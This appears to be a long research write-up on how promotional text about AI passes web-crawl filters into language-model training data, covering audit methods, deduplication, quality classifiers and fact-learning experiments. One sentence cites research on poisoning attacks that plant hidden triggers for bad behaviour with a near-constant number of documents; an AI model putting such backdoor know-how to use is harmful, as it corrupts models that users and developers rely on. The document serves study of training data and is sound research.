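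The list has 685 terms, and any one of 221 of them is enough to flag a document. These include fictional machines such as HAL 9000, AI safety organizations, AI companies such as OpenAI, and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other 464 flag a document only if it contains both one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 terms that mostly suggest danger, such as "kills", "manipulates" or "extinction".

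The two terms can be anywhere in the document, and some terms on the list are very common words. "Goals" is included because writing about AI risk often discusses an AI's goals, but it could also flag a report on a robot football tournament that mentions the goals scored. "Transformers", which can mean electrical equipment or toys as well as neural networks, is among the twenty terms that flagged the most documents. Many of the flagged documents are about biology, ecology and the military, which also suggests that the list overcounts.

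The team accepted this because they cared more about missing as little as possible. They tuned the list on 529 documents they had labeled by hand, 230 of which described AIs or other nonhuman minds in conflict with humans. The list had to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data. The 9.30 percent figure therefore partly reflects the limit the team set. With a limit of 5 percent, they would presumably have had a shorter list and a lower figure.

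The list can also miss text about AI, and it is most likely to miss cheerful promotional text. The irrigation announcement contains "AI" but no criticism of it, so it would be flagged only if it also contained one of the general AI terms, as many real releases do when they list "machine learning" as a market segment. The team tested the list on descriptions of dangerous AI, so its success rate on market reports is unknown.

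The list also doesn't separate promotion from research, news or fiction. One flagged document is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free course on professional networking and a guest then talks about "genocidal conflict" between humans and an equally intelligent species. It is listed as AI discourse, but the course it promotes has nothing to do with AI. Two other flagged documents are a news story about military ethics and a column about types of AI that developers should avoid.

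### Most of the audited text is older than ChatGPT

Wettig et al. and Tice et al. both took their text from DCLM, a public collection of Common Crawl pages for training experiments. According to Hojel et al., DCLM's pool covers 89 snapshots from 2013 to week 49 of 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, about a week before that period ended. The WebOrganizer shares and the 9.30 percent figure are therefore based on text that predates almost all of the generative-AI boom and the press releases that came with it.

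The 7.88 percent figure may be based partly on later text. Half of the midtraining data came from DCLM, but most of the rest came from ClimbMix, a dataset released in 2025. Parmar and colleagues' labeled documents go up to August 2023.

Text about AI probably makes up a larger share of newer crawls, but we can't calculate how much larger from the old figures. The make-up of a crawl can change considerably in a few years. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) tracked junk text, much of it pornographic, in six snapshots of the Chinese part of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. The kinds of junk varied from year to year, and in one snapshot junk made up 79.5 percent of the total. English market reports may not follow the same pattern, but an audit of them would also have to cover several years.

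Newer corpora are available for such audits. The corpus Hojel and colleagues labeled includes crawls up to September 2024. FineWeb, another public corpus built from Common Crawl, includes crawls up to June 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools website owners use against AI crawlers.

### Counting phrases and websites

Templated reports repeat the same phrases, so one rough way to measure them is to count a phrase like "is projected to grow at a CAGR of". Infini-gram, a public search engine for training corpora, can do this in a fraction of a second. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. This puts all the positions where the phrase begins next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then counts the positions from first to last.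 Finding each one takes about 42 halvings in a corpus of five trillion tokens, since $2^{42} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{12}$.

The count is a number of occurrences, and turning it into a share of the corpus takes some assumptions. If a phrase occurs $c$ times in a corpus of $N$ tokens, and each release uses it $r$ times and has $L$ tokens, the releases make up a share of

$$\frac{cL}{rN}.$$

Suppose a search finds a phrase two million times in a corpus of five trillion tokens, and a typical press release has 600 tokens and uses the phrase twice. The corpus would then contain one million releases totaling 600 million tokens, or 0.012 percent of its text. If a typical release used the phrase only once, the share would be twice as high.

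Even with good values for $r$ and $L$, the result could be far off. The phrase also occurs in releases about unrelated products, such as children's clothing, and in articles that quote a forecast to criticize it. Requiring "artificial intelligence" in the same document helps only partly, because reports on many industries now mention AI as a trend. The search also misses releases with slightly different wording, such as "is expected to expand at a compound annual growth rate of", and could miss a chatbot's rewrite entirely. Phrase counts are therefore more useful for comparing the same phrase across years or corpora than for estimating a total.

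Counts also depend on which version of a corpus the index covers. An index of a deduplicated corpus might contain one copy of a press release that appeared on fifty websites, so a low count could reflect the filtering rather than how often the text appeared on the web.

Counting pages from newswire sites such as PR Newswire, by contrast, finds releases however they are worded, but it also includes earnings reports and product recalls, and it misses copies on other sites. Those copies could be spread across many small sites. In the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, about 18,500 websites had more than a thousand documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer.

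### Blocked crawlers

The promotional share of a crawl can also grow without any new promotion. Many news publishers now tell AI crawlers not to collect their pages, while a firm that pays to distribute a press release has good reason to allow them. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages about AI, of which 600 are news articles and 400 are promotional. If the publishers of half the articles block the crawler, 300 articles and 400 promotional pages remain, and the promotional share rises from 40 to 57 percent.

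A publisher's block on crawlers may not cover the press releases on its own site. Websites state their rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, and each subdomain has its own. A newspaper could therefore block crawlers from its journalism but leave open a subdomain of syndicated releases, like those that carried Grand View Research's forecasts.

The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Developers can still use older snapshots that contain pages now blocked, and some publishers of promotional text may block crawlers too. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) considers how blocks affect the political balance of training data, but no one seems to have measured how they affect the share of promotional text.

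### How to measure the share directly

A direct audit would need a sample of pages, reliable labels for their subject and purpose, and a correction for labeling errors. All the necessary data is public.

An auditor of promotional text could sample pages from Common Crawl's index, which lists every page in a snapshot. Visokay and colleagues drew pages from it with known probabilities so that they could scale their results up to the whole crawl. They also excluded very short pages, and an auditor could do the same. This removed 42 percent of all captures, but such pages contribute few tokens.

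Most pages have nothing to do with AI, so a purely random sample would waste most of the labelers' time. A keyword list can help here even if it is inaccurate. Suppose it flags 10 percent of pages, and the auditors label 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged ones. Among the flagged pages, they find 600 about AI, of which 150 are promotional. Among the unflagged pages, they find ten about AI, of which six are promotional. The estimated share of promotional AI pages in the crawl is then

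$$0.10 \times \frac{150}{2000} + 0.90 \times \frac{6}{2000} = 1.02\%.$$

The same calculation gives 3.45 percent for all pages about AI, so about 30 percent of the AI pages would be promotional. The six unflagged pages account for roughly a quarter of the promotional total because each represents many other pages. If the sample had happened to include three or ten such pages instead of six, the estimate would have been 0.9 or 1.2 percent. The auditors should therefore label more unflagged pages than flagged ones. They should also weight pages by length if they want to estimate the share of tokens.

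The labelers would need clear rules for borderline cases, such as a fintech forecast with a single paragraph on AI, or a company's announcement of a new model, which may contain both real test results and a sales pitch. Two people should label each page independently, and the auditors should publish how often the two disagreed. Common Crawl keeps the original HTML of each page, so labelers could check it for a "sponsored" banner that is missing from the extracted text.

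People can label thousands of pages but not billions, so a large audit would still need a classifier, and rare categories are very sensitive to a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier catches a fraction $s$ of the promotional AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of all other pages, and it flags a share $q$ in total, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of promotional pages ($s = 0.90$), wrongly flags 1 percent of other pages ($f = 0.01$), and flags 1.5 percent of the crawl. The true share of promotional pages is then about 0.56 percent, and two thirds of the flagged pages are mistakes. An uncorrected count would be almost three times the true share, even though the classifier is right about 99 percent of the time. The auditors would have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from hand-labeled pages, and repeat this for each year because the style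 of promotional text changes.

A crawl audit would not show how many of these pages reach a training corpus, but the auditors could look up the same pages in a released corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes such a search for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them appeared in FineWeb with a timestamp that matched to the second. The crawl that included this page had captured 34 maze pages, and a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3 percent of maze pages, which predicts about one page in FineWeb. The same search with a few thousand press releases about AI would show what fraction of them passes the filters.

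## Promotional pages in filtered corpora: what the filters keep

Developers of open corpora filter web pages with site blocklists, rules about a page's form, near-duplicate removal and often a quality classifier. A fluent promotional page can pass all of them if its wording is distinctive enough. Suppose the invented announcement about AI in greenhouse irrigation has all the usual parts of a press release and is 400 words long, or about 2,600 characters.

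### Blocklists and rules about form

FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, is among the best documented filtered corpora. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of text. They tested their choices by training small models on different versions of the corpus and comparing benchmark scores.

FineWeb's filtering starts with a blocklist of adult websites, which wouldn't affect a newswire or a local newspaper. A list of spam sites like Olmo 3's might include a few free press-release sites, but a widely distributed release has copies elsewhere. FineWeb then keeps pages that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English, which an announcement written in English easily passes.

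The Gopher rules come next. DeepMind researchers wrote them for a 2021 language model of the same name. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer filtering pipeline that includes these rules and lists their exact limits. The table compares some of these limits with plausible values for the announcement.

| Rule | Limit | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 100,000 | 400 |
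| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters | 5.5 |
| Symbols per word | At most 0.10 | 0.05, even if percent signs count |
| Words that contain letters | At least 80% | 90% |
| Common words such as "the" and "of" | At least 2 | More than 100 |
| Characters in repeated five-word sequences | At most 15% | 8% |

Even the sentence with the most figures, which gives the market's value and growth rate, is within the limits. Three of its 26 words are numbers, so 88 percent contain letters. A page made up mostly of a table of yearly market values would fail.

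The page is most likely to fail the repetition rule, because search-optimized text repeats its key phrase. "AI in greenhouse irrigation market" has 34 characters, so six mentions take up 204 of the page's 2,600 characters, or about 8 percent. Twelve mentions would take up almost 16 percent, and the page would fail. The rule therefore limits keyword stuffing, but a publisher can stay under the limit by sometimes writing "the market" instead.

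C4, an older corpus made from a 2019 crawl, has a rule that deletes every line that doesn't end with punctuation. This rule would remove the announcement's headline but keep the forecast, along with "Request a free sample of the full report" if it ends with a period. Penedo and colleagues found that the rule removed about 30 percent of all tokens. C4's other rules, which delete text such as cookie notices and pages containing curly brackets, together removed only 7 percent and gave better results than the punctuation rule alone. FineWeb uses those other rules and adds its own for short, repeated and unpunctuated lines. None of these rules should remove a page of ordinary paragraphs.

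FLUX also removes individual lines, including "Follow us", "Subscribe now" and anything that resembles a navigation menu. It drops the whole page if this removes more than 5 percent of the words, which is 20 words here. A release could fail because it lists its market segments on one line, separated by vertical bars, which the program treats as a menu. The same release written in full sentences would pass, but without some of the lines that identify it as marketing.

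In one FLUX test on part of a 2025 crawl, these rules cut about 79 million English documents to 38 million. They removed some 9 million for having fewer than 50 words, nearly 15 million for being too repetitive, and another 6.6 million for having too few common words, as lists of keywords do. The rules are good at catching pages that aren't really prose, but a press release is prose, so it can pass them.

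### Copies and near-copies

Near-duplicate removal is the step most likely to reduce the number of market announcements, because publishers distribute so many copies of them. FineWeb uses MinHash, which lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a page, turns each sequence into a number with a hash function, and records the smallest number. It does this with 112 hash functions, so each page gets a signature of 112 numbers.

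The signatures can be used to estimate how similar two pages are without comparing their full text. Let $s$ be the number of five-word sequences that both pages contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. For each hash function, the two pages have the same smallest hash value with probability $s$.

FineWeb divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The numbers in a given group all agree with probability $s^8$, so the chance that at least one of the 14 groups agrees is

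$$P = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

In a blog post about the corpus, Hugging Face says the probability that the program finds a copy is 56 percent at a similarity of 0.7, 77 percent at 0.75, 92 percent at 0.8 and 98.8 percent at 0.85. A straight copy on another site has a similarity close to 1, so the program will almost certainly find it.

Deduplication can still miss copies if the extracted text includes a lot of material from the host site. If a newspaper's page adds 200 words of menus and unrelated headlines to the 400-word announcement, the similarity to the original falls to 0.66 and the probability of a match to 42 percent. This is one reason text extraction matters. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained too many menus, so they extracted the text from the original pages instead.

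The same publisher's announcement about another market is much harder to catch. A 400-word page has 396 five-word sequences. Changing one word alters the five sequences that contain it, so changing 40 scattered words alters 200 sequences and leaves 196. The two pages together have $396+200=596$ different sequences, which gives

$$s = \frac{196}{596} \approx 0.33, \qquad P \approx 0.002.$$

The program would match these two pages about once in 500 attempts, although 90 percent of their words are the same. The result depends heavily on where the changes are:

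| How 40 of the 400 words differ | Sequences in common | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage of 40 words | 352 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Eight passages of 5 words | 324 | 0.69 | 53% |
| Twenty pairs of words | 276 | 0.53 | 9% |
| Forty single words | 196 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

The variable parts of a market-report template are spread throughout the text, since the market's name and the figures recur in most paragraphs. Real releases about different markets also tend to differ in more than 40 words, because they give different causes of growth and list different companies. Most pairs would therefore fall well below the similarity at which FineWeb's settings work reliably.

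In principle, a publisher's many releases could still end up in one cluster through chains of matches. FineWeb treats pages A and B as duplicates of each other if both match page C, and it keeps only one page per cluster. A publisher with a thousand releases gives each of them 999 chances to match another. But suppose that all the releases change the same 40 positions and never use the same replacement words. Any match must then come from the 196 sequences of fixed wording. For one hash function, the smallest number comes from those sequences with probability $196/396$. The chance that a release has even one group of eight numbers that could match another release is

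$$1-\left(1-\left(\tfrac{196}{396}\right)^8\right)^{14} \approx 4.9\%.$$

So on average at least 95 percent of the releases would remain, however many the publisher wrote.

Other settings change the cutoff. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes deduplication with 450 groups of 20 hashes, which catches 99.5 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but only about one in ten million with a similarity of 0.33. The extra computing power therefore finds more close copies but fewer releases from the same template. Neither setting would catch chatbot rewrites like the ones on Notion and Claude's public pages, because they share hardly any five-word sequences with the original.

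FLUX compares paragraphs instead of whole pages, and drops a paragraph if more than 80 percent of its word sequences have appeared before. This would remove the publisher's standard description of itself, which is the same in every release. A paragraph in which one word in ten is new would stay, since only about half of its five-word sequences would have appeared before. The forecast could therefore enter the corpus without the paragraph that identifies its author as a seller of market reports. If enough paragraphs in a page are duplicates, FLUX drops the whole page.

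### Within one crawl or across all of them

FineWeb removes duplicates from each crawl separately. A press release that stays online for ten crawls can therefore appear ten times in the corpus, even if deduplication removes every extra copy within each crawl.

Penedo and colleagues chose this after first trying to remove duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and working backward. That deleted up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of the result scored little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates.

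To find out why, the team took one crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens left after deduplication, and another on text that had been deleted as duplicates of later pages. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so they turn up again in later crawls and deduplication deletes the older copies. An advertisement that was online for a month has no later copy, so it is kept. Removing near-duplicates can therefore raise the share of promotional text in the remaining data, if that text is short-lived or varies its wording. Removing duplicates only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

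Deduplication practices still vary. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from the whole Olmo 3 corpus at once, which limits how often a release can recur, although they deliberately repeated pages with high quality scores.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese that treats duplication as a sign of importance. The deduplication program keeps one copy of each page and gives it a higher weight if it had many copies. Developers can then choose to repeat heavily weighted pages in training. The weight has an upper limit, because a very large number of copies suggests spam or boilerplate. An announcement on a few dozen sites might well stay below that limit, in which case paying for distribution would increase its influence on the model.

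### What the quality classifiers select

The last filter is usually a quality classifier. Two are especially common in open corpora, and they favor different kinds of text.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier estimates a page's educational value. It is a small model trained to reproduce the ratings that Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, gave to a sample of pages. The DCLM project's classifier, DCLM-fasttext, uses single words and pairs of words to estimate how closely a page resembles a reference collection. That collection consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a web forum where people ask for simple explanations.

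Wettig and colleagues applied each classifier to their 200-billion-token corpus and kept the best 30 billion tokens, or 15 percent. The table gives the share of several formats before and after filtering. The figures in brackets, calculated from those shares, are the percentage of each format's tokens that remained.

| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% (11%) | 0.6% (3%) |
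| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% (5%) | 2.8% (4%) |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% (14%) | 3.1% (15%) |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% (3%) | 1.4% (10%) |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (63%) | 6.9% (29%) |

Both classifiers removed most product pages. DCLM-fasttext also removed nearly all organizational news, perhaps because a press release doesn't read much like a chatbot's answer. FineWeb-Edu kept considerably more of that news but removed more of the spam. Both classifiers kept listicles at about the same rate as the average page. An article on the ten best AI writing tools could therefore be more likely to pass the filters than a market announcement, though both are promotional.

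These are averages for broad formats, and the subject matters too, especially with FineWeb-Edu, which nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology pages and halved that of finance and business. If format and subject affected the score independently, FineWeb-Edu would keep about 44 percent of organizational news on science and technology, but only 6 percent of organizational news on finance and business. With DCLM-fasttext, the figures would be 5 and 2 percent. The independence assumption is rough, but these estimates suggest that the irrigation announcement would be more likely to be kept if more of its 400 words were about how the sensors work and fewer were about revenue.

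As a rough calculation, suppose a publisher writes 1,000 announcements from one template and each appears on 30 sites, making 30,000 pages in a single crawl. All of them pass the rules about form. Near-duplicate removal deletes the copies but hardly any of the 1,000 different announcements. If the classifier then treats these like average organizational news, about 115 remain with FineWeb-Edu and 26 with DCLM-fasttext. With either classifier, about 97 percent of the reduction comes from removing exact or nearly exact copies. Filtering would remove fewer pages from an equally large set with no copies.

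Rewriting a press release might also change how the classifier scores it. Filtering with DCLM-fasttext more than doubled the share of pages in question-and-answer formats, both forums and lists of frequently asked questions. When a chatbot rewrites a press release about a forecast as an article with questions and answers, the new version probably resembles the reference collection more than the original did. Nobody seems to have tested this on market reports, though it would only require scoring a few hundred releases and their rewrites.

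### Marketing in the highest quality tier

Idahl and colleagues tested whether a high quality score rules out marketing. They used Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus whose developers sorted pages into five quality tiers with a combination of classifiers. Idahl's team labeled 10,000 documents from each tier with propella-1, their own set of models for describing training data.

Documents in the higher tiers were, on average, better written and denser in information. But even the "high" tier contained pure marketing, documents with heavy commercial bias, incomplete documents, and documents with little information.

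This is expected with a single score, since a page written to sell a product can also explain its subject well, and the explanation may put it in the top tier. The result shows only that the tier doesn't exclude marketing, not that marketing is common there.

What a filter keeps also depends on how the labels are defined. In the team's instructions, "moderate" bias covers sponsored content of some actual use. The next level, "heavy", covers content that is mainly promotional but has some informational elements, such as a marketing article disguised as information. "Pure marketing" has no real informational value beyond the promotion. The irrigation announcement could be moderate or heavy, depending on whether the labeler regards its forecast as information. Labelers also check whether a text mentions alternatives or drawbacks, which market announcements rarely do.

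A model produced these labels, so they carry the risk of shared mistakes mentioned earlier. On 3,000 test documents, the version of propella-1 that labeled the large corpora had an overall agreement score of 0.78 with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, where 1 would be perfect. That score averages 17 labels, so agreement on commercial bias alone may differ. Mistakes in the labels are a bigger concern than sampling error. If 1 percent of a tier were pure marketing, an estimate from 10,000 documents would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of that.

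### Little spam, many product pages

Filtered corpora often contain very little spam. Gowtham and colleagues sorted the finished FLUX corpus into Wettig and colleagues' categories, and only 0.51 percent of it was spam or ads. They take this as evidence that the filters remove low-value content.

But product pages made up 14.36 percent of the same corpus and listicles another 7.50 percent. Both shares are higher than the 11.5 and 3.1 percent in Wettig and colleagues' corpus before quality filtering. The two corpora come from different years, and one team may have counted documents while the other counted tokens, so the comparison doesn't prove that FLUX's filters favor these formats. The spam share is still a poor measure of promotion, because a competent sales page counts as a product page rather than spam.

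FLUX's way of choosing pages may contribute to this. A page enters the corpus if it passes either of two classifiers. One is DCLM-fasttext, with a stricter threshold than usual. The other scores pages on how closely they resemble the practice questions of nine benchmarks. To train it, the team compared about a million pages with those questions, used pages from the most similar tenth as good examples, and drew the bad examples at random from the rest. Some of the benchmarks test common sense about everyday objects, so a detailed description of a garden sprinkler might score quite well.

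Benchmark scores can favor other promotional formats, too. Wettig and colleagues estimated which mixture of formats would give the best results on two popular benchmarks. Their mixture had no spam and hardly any organizational news, but it raised the share of listicles from 3.1 to 5.7 percent.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, an earlier project by the FLUX team, is one pipeline that does name promotional text as a target. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) write that its final classifier should separate informative documents from text that is "generic, promotional, or low-value despite being well-formed", which describes market announcements well. The best version of the classifier again relied on similarity to benchmarks. A model trained on its selection averaged 53.8 percent, compared with 51.4 percent when the classifier was trained on the same kind of reference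 text as DCLM-fasttext. The team judged the classifiers by these scores and didn't report how much promotional text each one removed. FLUX kept the benchmark-based method, and its 14 percent share of product pages suggests that the method doesn't filter out sales copy very well.

### The case for the filters

The filters raise benchmark scores, as their developers intended. In Wettig and colleagues' tests, a model trained on unfiltered text (after basic cleaning and duplicate removal) averaged 51.6 percent on nine benchmarks. Training on the same amount of text chosen by FineWeb-Edu raised the average to 54.2 percent, and text chosen by DCLM-fasttext raised it to 55.1 percent. In FLUX's tests with small models, the average rose from 41.2 percent after text extraction to 48.2 percent after all the filters.

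Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from the kinds of pages it selects. Wettig and colleagues built a corpus with the same mixture of subjects and formats but chose the pages within each category at random. This corpus achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in the average score. The same method achieved only 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's improvement, so that classifier must be picking better pages within the categories. Fewer product pages and more encyclopedic articles seem to go along with better models, so there is some reason to expect developers to keep filtering out promotional text, even if they don't intend to.

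Nobody designed these filters to judge whether a page is true, and a filter that did would be hard to build. Some claims, such as forecasts for 2035, can't be checked yet. Removing everything commercial would also remove accurate specifications, prices and instructions that a useful model should know. Penedo and colleagues warn that too much filtering can leave too little text to train on. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding by Nemotron-CC's developers that standard rules about form removed 18 percent of high-quality tokens, and that models improved when the best-scoring pages were exempt from the rules. With that exemption, a fluent announcement with a high score would face even fewer checks.

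The benchmarks in these studies, however, don't show whether leftover marketing does harm. They cover school science, everyday situations and academic subjects, and a model could do well on all of them even if it treated every market forecast in its training data as fact. Developers could use Idahl and colleagues' labels to train one model with heavily commercial pages and one without, then compare the two models' statements about the products. The team hasn't yet tested whether filtering with its labels improves a model, and describes this as the most important next step.

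## Experiments on how models learn from repeated and unreliable text

Some promotional pages about AI pass every filter and end up in models' training data. Researchers usually study what models learn from particular text by inventing facts. A made-up person or company appears nowhere else in the training data, so the researchers know how often each fact appears and in what wording. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with market reports, and many of the models in the existing experiments are much smaller than current chatbots.

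### Exact copies and new wordings

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an early relative of Olmo 3, and added passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart, and others appeared ten times in different wordings. After each appearance, the probability the model gave to the right ending of a test sentence rose, then fell until the next appearance. A model learns a fact when these gains build up faster than they fade.

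Most of the fading happens early. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ it changes by about

$$\Delta R \approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. Exact copies produced larger gains at first, even on reworded test sentences. But the model forgot them faster in seven of nine comparisons, and 2,000 steps into the test the copies and the rewordings had produced similar gains overall.

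If too much other text separates two appearances of a fact, the model loses everything it gained from the first before it reaches the second. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact whose appearances are farther apart than some limit, however long it trains.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts and included each one between zero and 1,000 times per language in the pretraining text of new models, in a variety of wordings. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances, so the first hundred helped far more than the last hundred. Very little of this knowledge transferred between languages. In a small model trained on English and Arabic, a hundred appearances in one language helped about as much as a single appearance in the other. In a larger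 model, they helped about as much as six. An English press release should therefore have little effect on a model's answers in Arabic unless someone translates it.

These counts are hard to apply to a full-sized corpus. The smaller model probably trained on about 7 billion tokens, so a fact with 1,000 appearances came up roughly every 7 million tokens. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 1,000 appearances would be almost 6 billion tokens apart. Larger models gain more from each appearance, which partly offsets the difference. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the corpus, but they were planting hidden triggers for bad behavior rather than beliefs.

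Varied wording matters most when a model has to use a fact rather than recite the text it appeared in. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6 percent correctly. When the wording varied but the sentence order stayed the same, five biographies per person raised accuracy to 41 percent.

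The models trained on single biographies had apparently connected each detail to the text before it rather than to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to predict a person's employer from such a model's internal state. Just after the person's name, they did hardly better than guessing, and they succeeded only when the biography was about to mention the employer. With models trained on reworded and shuffled biographies, they could predict the employer as soon as the name had appeared.

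*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) includes a similar result for real films and their directors. Models answered more accurately when pretraining included more phrasings of each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varying the biographies of only some people made models better at answering questions about the rest. A model may therefore be better able to use a fact from a single press release if it is trained on a real corpus, where text on other subjects is varied, than if it is trained on identical templates.

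In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to finished models. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. After training on a repeated statement of a fact, the models could often state the fact but not apply it, for example to work out whether a zorvathine vessel can hold liquid nitrogen. Their scores were 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer that contained the fact than when the answer had to be right. With 24 varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training for longer on the repeated statement didn't consistently make the models better at applying the fact.

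The team also taught the models twenty facts in a row. Models trained on repeated statements then answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. The wording of the *later* facts was mainly responsible, because repetitive training on new facts left the models unable to use the old ones. Yet even when a model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained more than two thirds of the initial rise in the probability of the original sentence. A model's wrong answer about a press release is therefore weak evidence that training on it had no lasting effect.

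These experiments suggest why a thousand reworded versions of a template may teach a model more than a thousand exact copies. Duplicate removal deletes most exact copies but few reworded releases, and even if all the copies remained, the model would mostly learn to reproduce them word for word. Each reworded release is about a different market, so the repetition does little to teach the model any one forecast. But all of them repeat the general claims that AI is transforming the industry and that its market will grow by a double-digit percentage every year. The template's fixed order probably limits the effect, as fixed order did with the biographies. Chatbot rewrites that change the order as well as the wording may teach these claims more effectively.

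*Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added or removed training documents about particular facts. Adding documents generally helped the model learn a fact, and removing them generally hindered it. But the model failed to learn some facts despite the extra documents, and learned others even after researchers removed documents about them.

### Acting on statements from training

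A marketing claim could also affect what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention it. Acting on a statement that appeared only in training is called out-of-context learning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* by training models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One description said that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German. The model then had to respond as Pangolin to an ordinary English question, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers and the prompt didn't mention German.

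Models recalled the descriptions much more easily than they acted on them. After training on 300 exact copies of each description, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training. The team attributes the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, GPT-3 succeeded 17 percent of the time. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two training documents. The best model succeeded 9 percent of the time.

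Success rose with model size, and GPT-3 is now very old, so current models probably do better. Similarly, a model trained on a market report might recommend diagnostic software more readily to a hospital manager, whether or not it can quote the forecast. Tests that only measure recall of market figures would miss this effect.

### Useful text mixed with junk

Promotional text might also harm a model by using up its capacity to store other facts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that their small models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

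They then made seven eighths of the training text junk. In most tests, the junk was biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, so many that the model had almost no chance of learning any of them. The table compares these models' capacity for useful facts with that of a model that saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

| Junk text | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
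|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, with a label on the useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people, with a label on the useful text | 300 | Unchanged |

The label was a special token at the start of every useful document. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but the model learned to store more of the text that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

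Market reports resemble both kinds of junk. Their stock phrases are like the 1,000 constantly repeated biographies, which did no damage, but their figures are more like the random biographies, because each market has its own figures and a model can't work them out from anything else. AI marketing makes up far less than seven eighths of any known corpus, so a twentyfold loss isn't a realistic estimate for a chatbot. The loss would presumably be greatest for useful facts that are rare.

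This experiment used small models and artificial text, but later researchers have tested source labels on more realistic data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts a page's web address in front of its text for most of training, then leaves the addresses out at the end so that the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33 percent faster. The researchers didn't know why, and they didn't measure how much junk text reduces a model's knowledge.

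Labels may have to be quite specific to be useful. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed labels for subject or quality needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A simple "promotional" tag might therefore do little, although nobody seems to have tested one. Labels can also make models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels did about as well as the others.

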